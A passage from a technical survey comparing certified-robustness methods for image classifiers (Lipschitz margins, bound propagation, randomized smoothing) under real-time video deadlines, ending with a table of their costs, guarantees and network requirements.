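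The Lipschitz certificate leaves 32 ms to spare. The operator could use that time to run a network 33 times as slow or to add more cameras. Batching doesn't help with a single camera because there is only one image, but with eight cameras the system could classify all eight frames in one batch.

Two of the bound-propagation methods, intervals and BCP, also meet the deadline, provided that training has made their bounds tight. Brau and colleagues write that relaxation-based verifiers are still too slow for soft real-time systems. That is true of Wong and Kolter's method here, and of most methods that compute linear bounds for every layer, but not of these two. Complete verification is far too slow; α,β-CROWN typically needed around 20 seconds to prove a CIFAR-100 image robust.

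Without batching, smoothing can classify only 33 noisy copies per frame. If it uses eight to choose the class and 25 to certify it, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$, it can certify the usual radius of 36/255 only when all 25 agree. Even if the classifier assigns 99% of all possible noisy copies to the chosen class, all 25 agree for only 78% of frames.

Batching raises the number of copies to 333. If 33 are used to choose the class and 300 to certify it, the system can certify a radius of 36/255 whenever about 80% of the 300 agree, and a radius of 0.5 when all of them do. One GPU can therefore certify live video with smoothing, as long as the radius is small and the network is this fast.

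A failure probability of 0.001 is too high for continuous use, since it allows up to 108 false certificates an hour on average. Reducing it to $10^{-12}$, which is low enough for a year of video, raises the required agreement from 80% to about 89% with the same number of copies.

Smoothing with 2,000 copies would need six GPUs to certify every frame, and smoothing with 100,100 would need 300. A single GPU could certify only one frame in six or one in 300, and an attacker could alter the frames in between. Adding cameras is also harder with smoothing, because one camera's noisy copies already fill the GPU. If eight cameras share the GPU, each frame gets about 41 copies. If smoothing uses eight of those copies to choose the class, certification at 36/255 fails when the network assigns two or more of the other 33 to a different class.

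Real networks for larger images often take longer than 1 ms. The ImageNet conformal predictor averages 12 ms per image, which would fit within the 33 ms if a single image takes no longer than the average. The segmentation network's 0.1-second limit guarantees only ten frames per second.

### Costs, guarantees and requirements

A single Lipschitz margin computation or smoothing vote produces a certified radius, whereas each run of bound propagation normally tests one radius. Brau and colleagues point out that a user can find the radius with a complete verifier by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Seven runs narrow the range to less than 1% of its original width.

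| | Lipschitz margin | Bound propagation | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | Constrained training, then seconds to hours to compute the constant | No setup for an existing network, but useful radii usually need special training | Training on noisy images, or adding a pretrained denoiser |
| Compute per input | 1 forward pass | About 3 passes with intervals, often thousands with linear bounds, seconds to minutes with branching | Usually 2,000 to 100,000 passes, but a few hundred can certify small radii |
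| Memory per input | About the same as ordinary classification | From about twice the ordinary amount to more than 1 GB | Adjustable, because copies can run in small batches |
| Usual norm | L2 | L-infinity, though linear bounds and BCP also handle L2 | L2, with normally distributed noise |
| Guarantee | Deterministic, for each input | Deterministic, for each input, and complete with enough branching | Correct for each input except with probability α, and only for the smoothed classifier |
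| Demands on the network | Known, small Lipschitz constants for all layers, which rules out standard attention | Access to the weights and a bounding rule for every operation | Any classifier that returns labels and can recognize noisy images |
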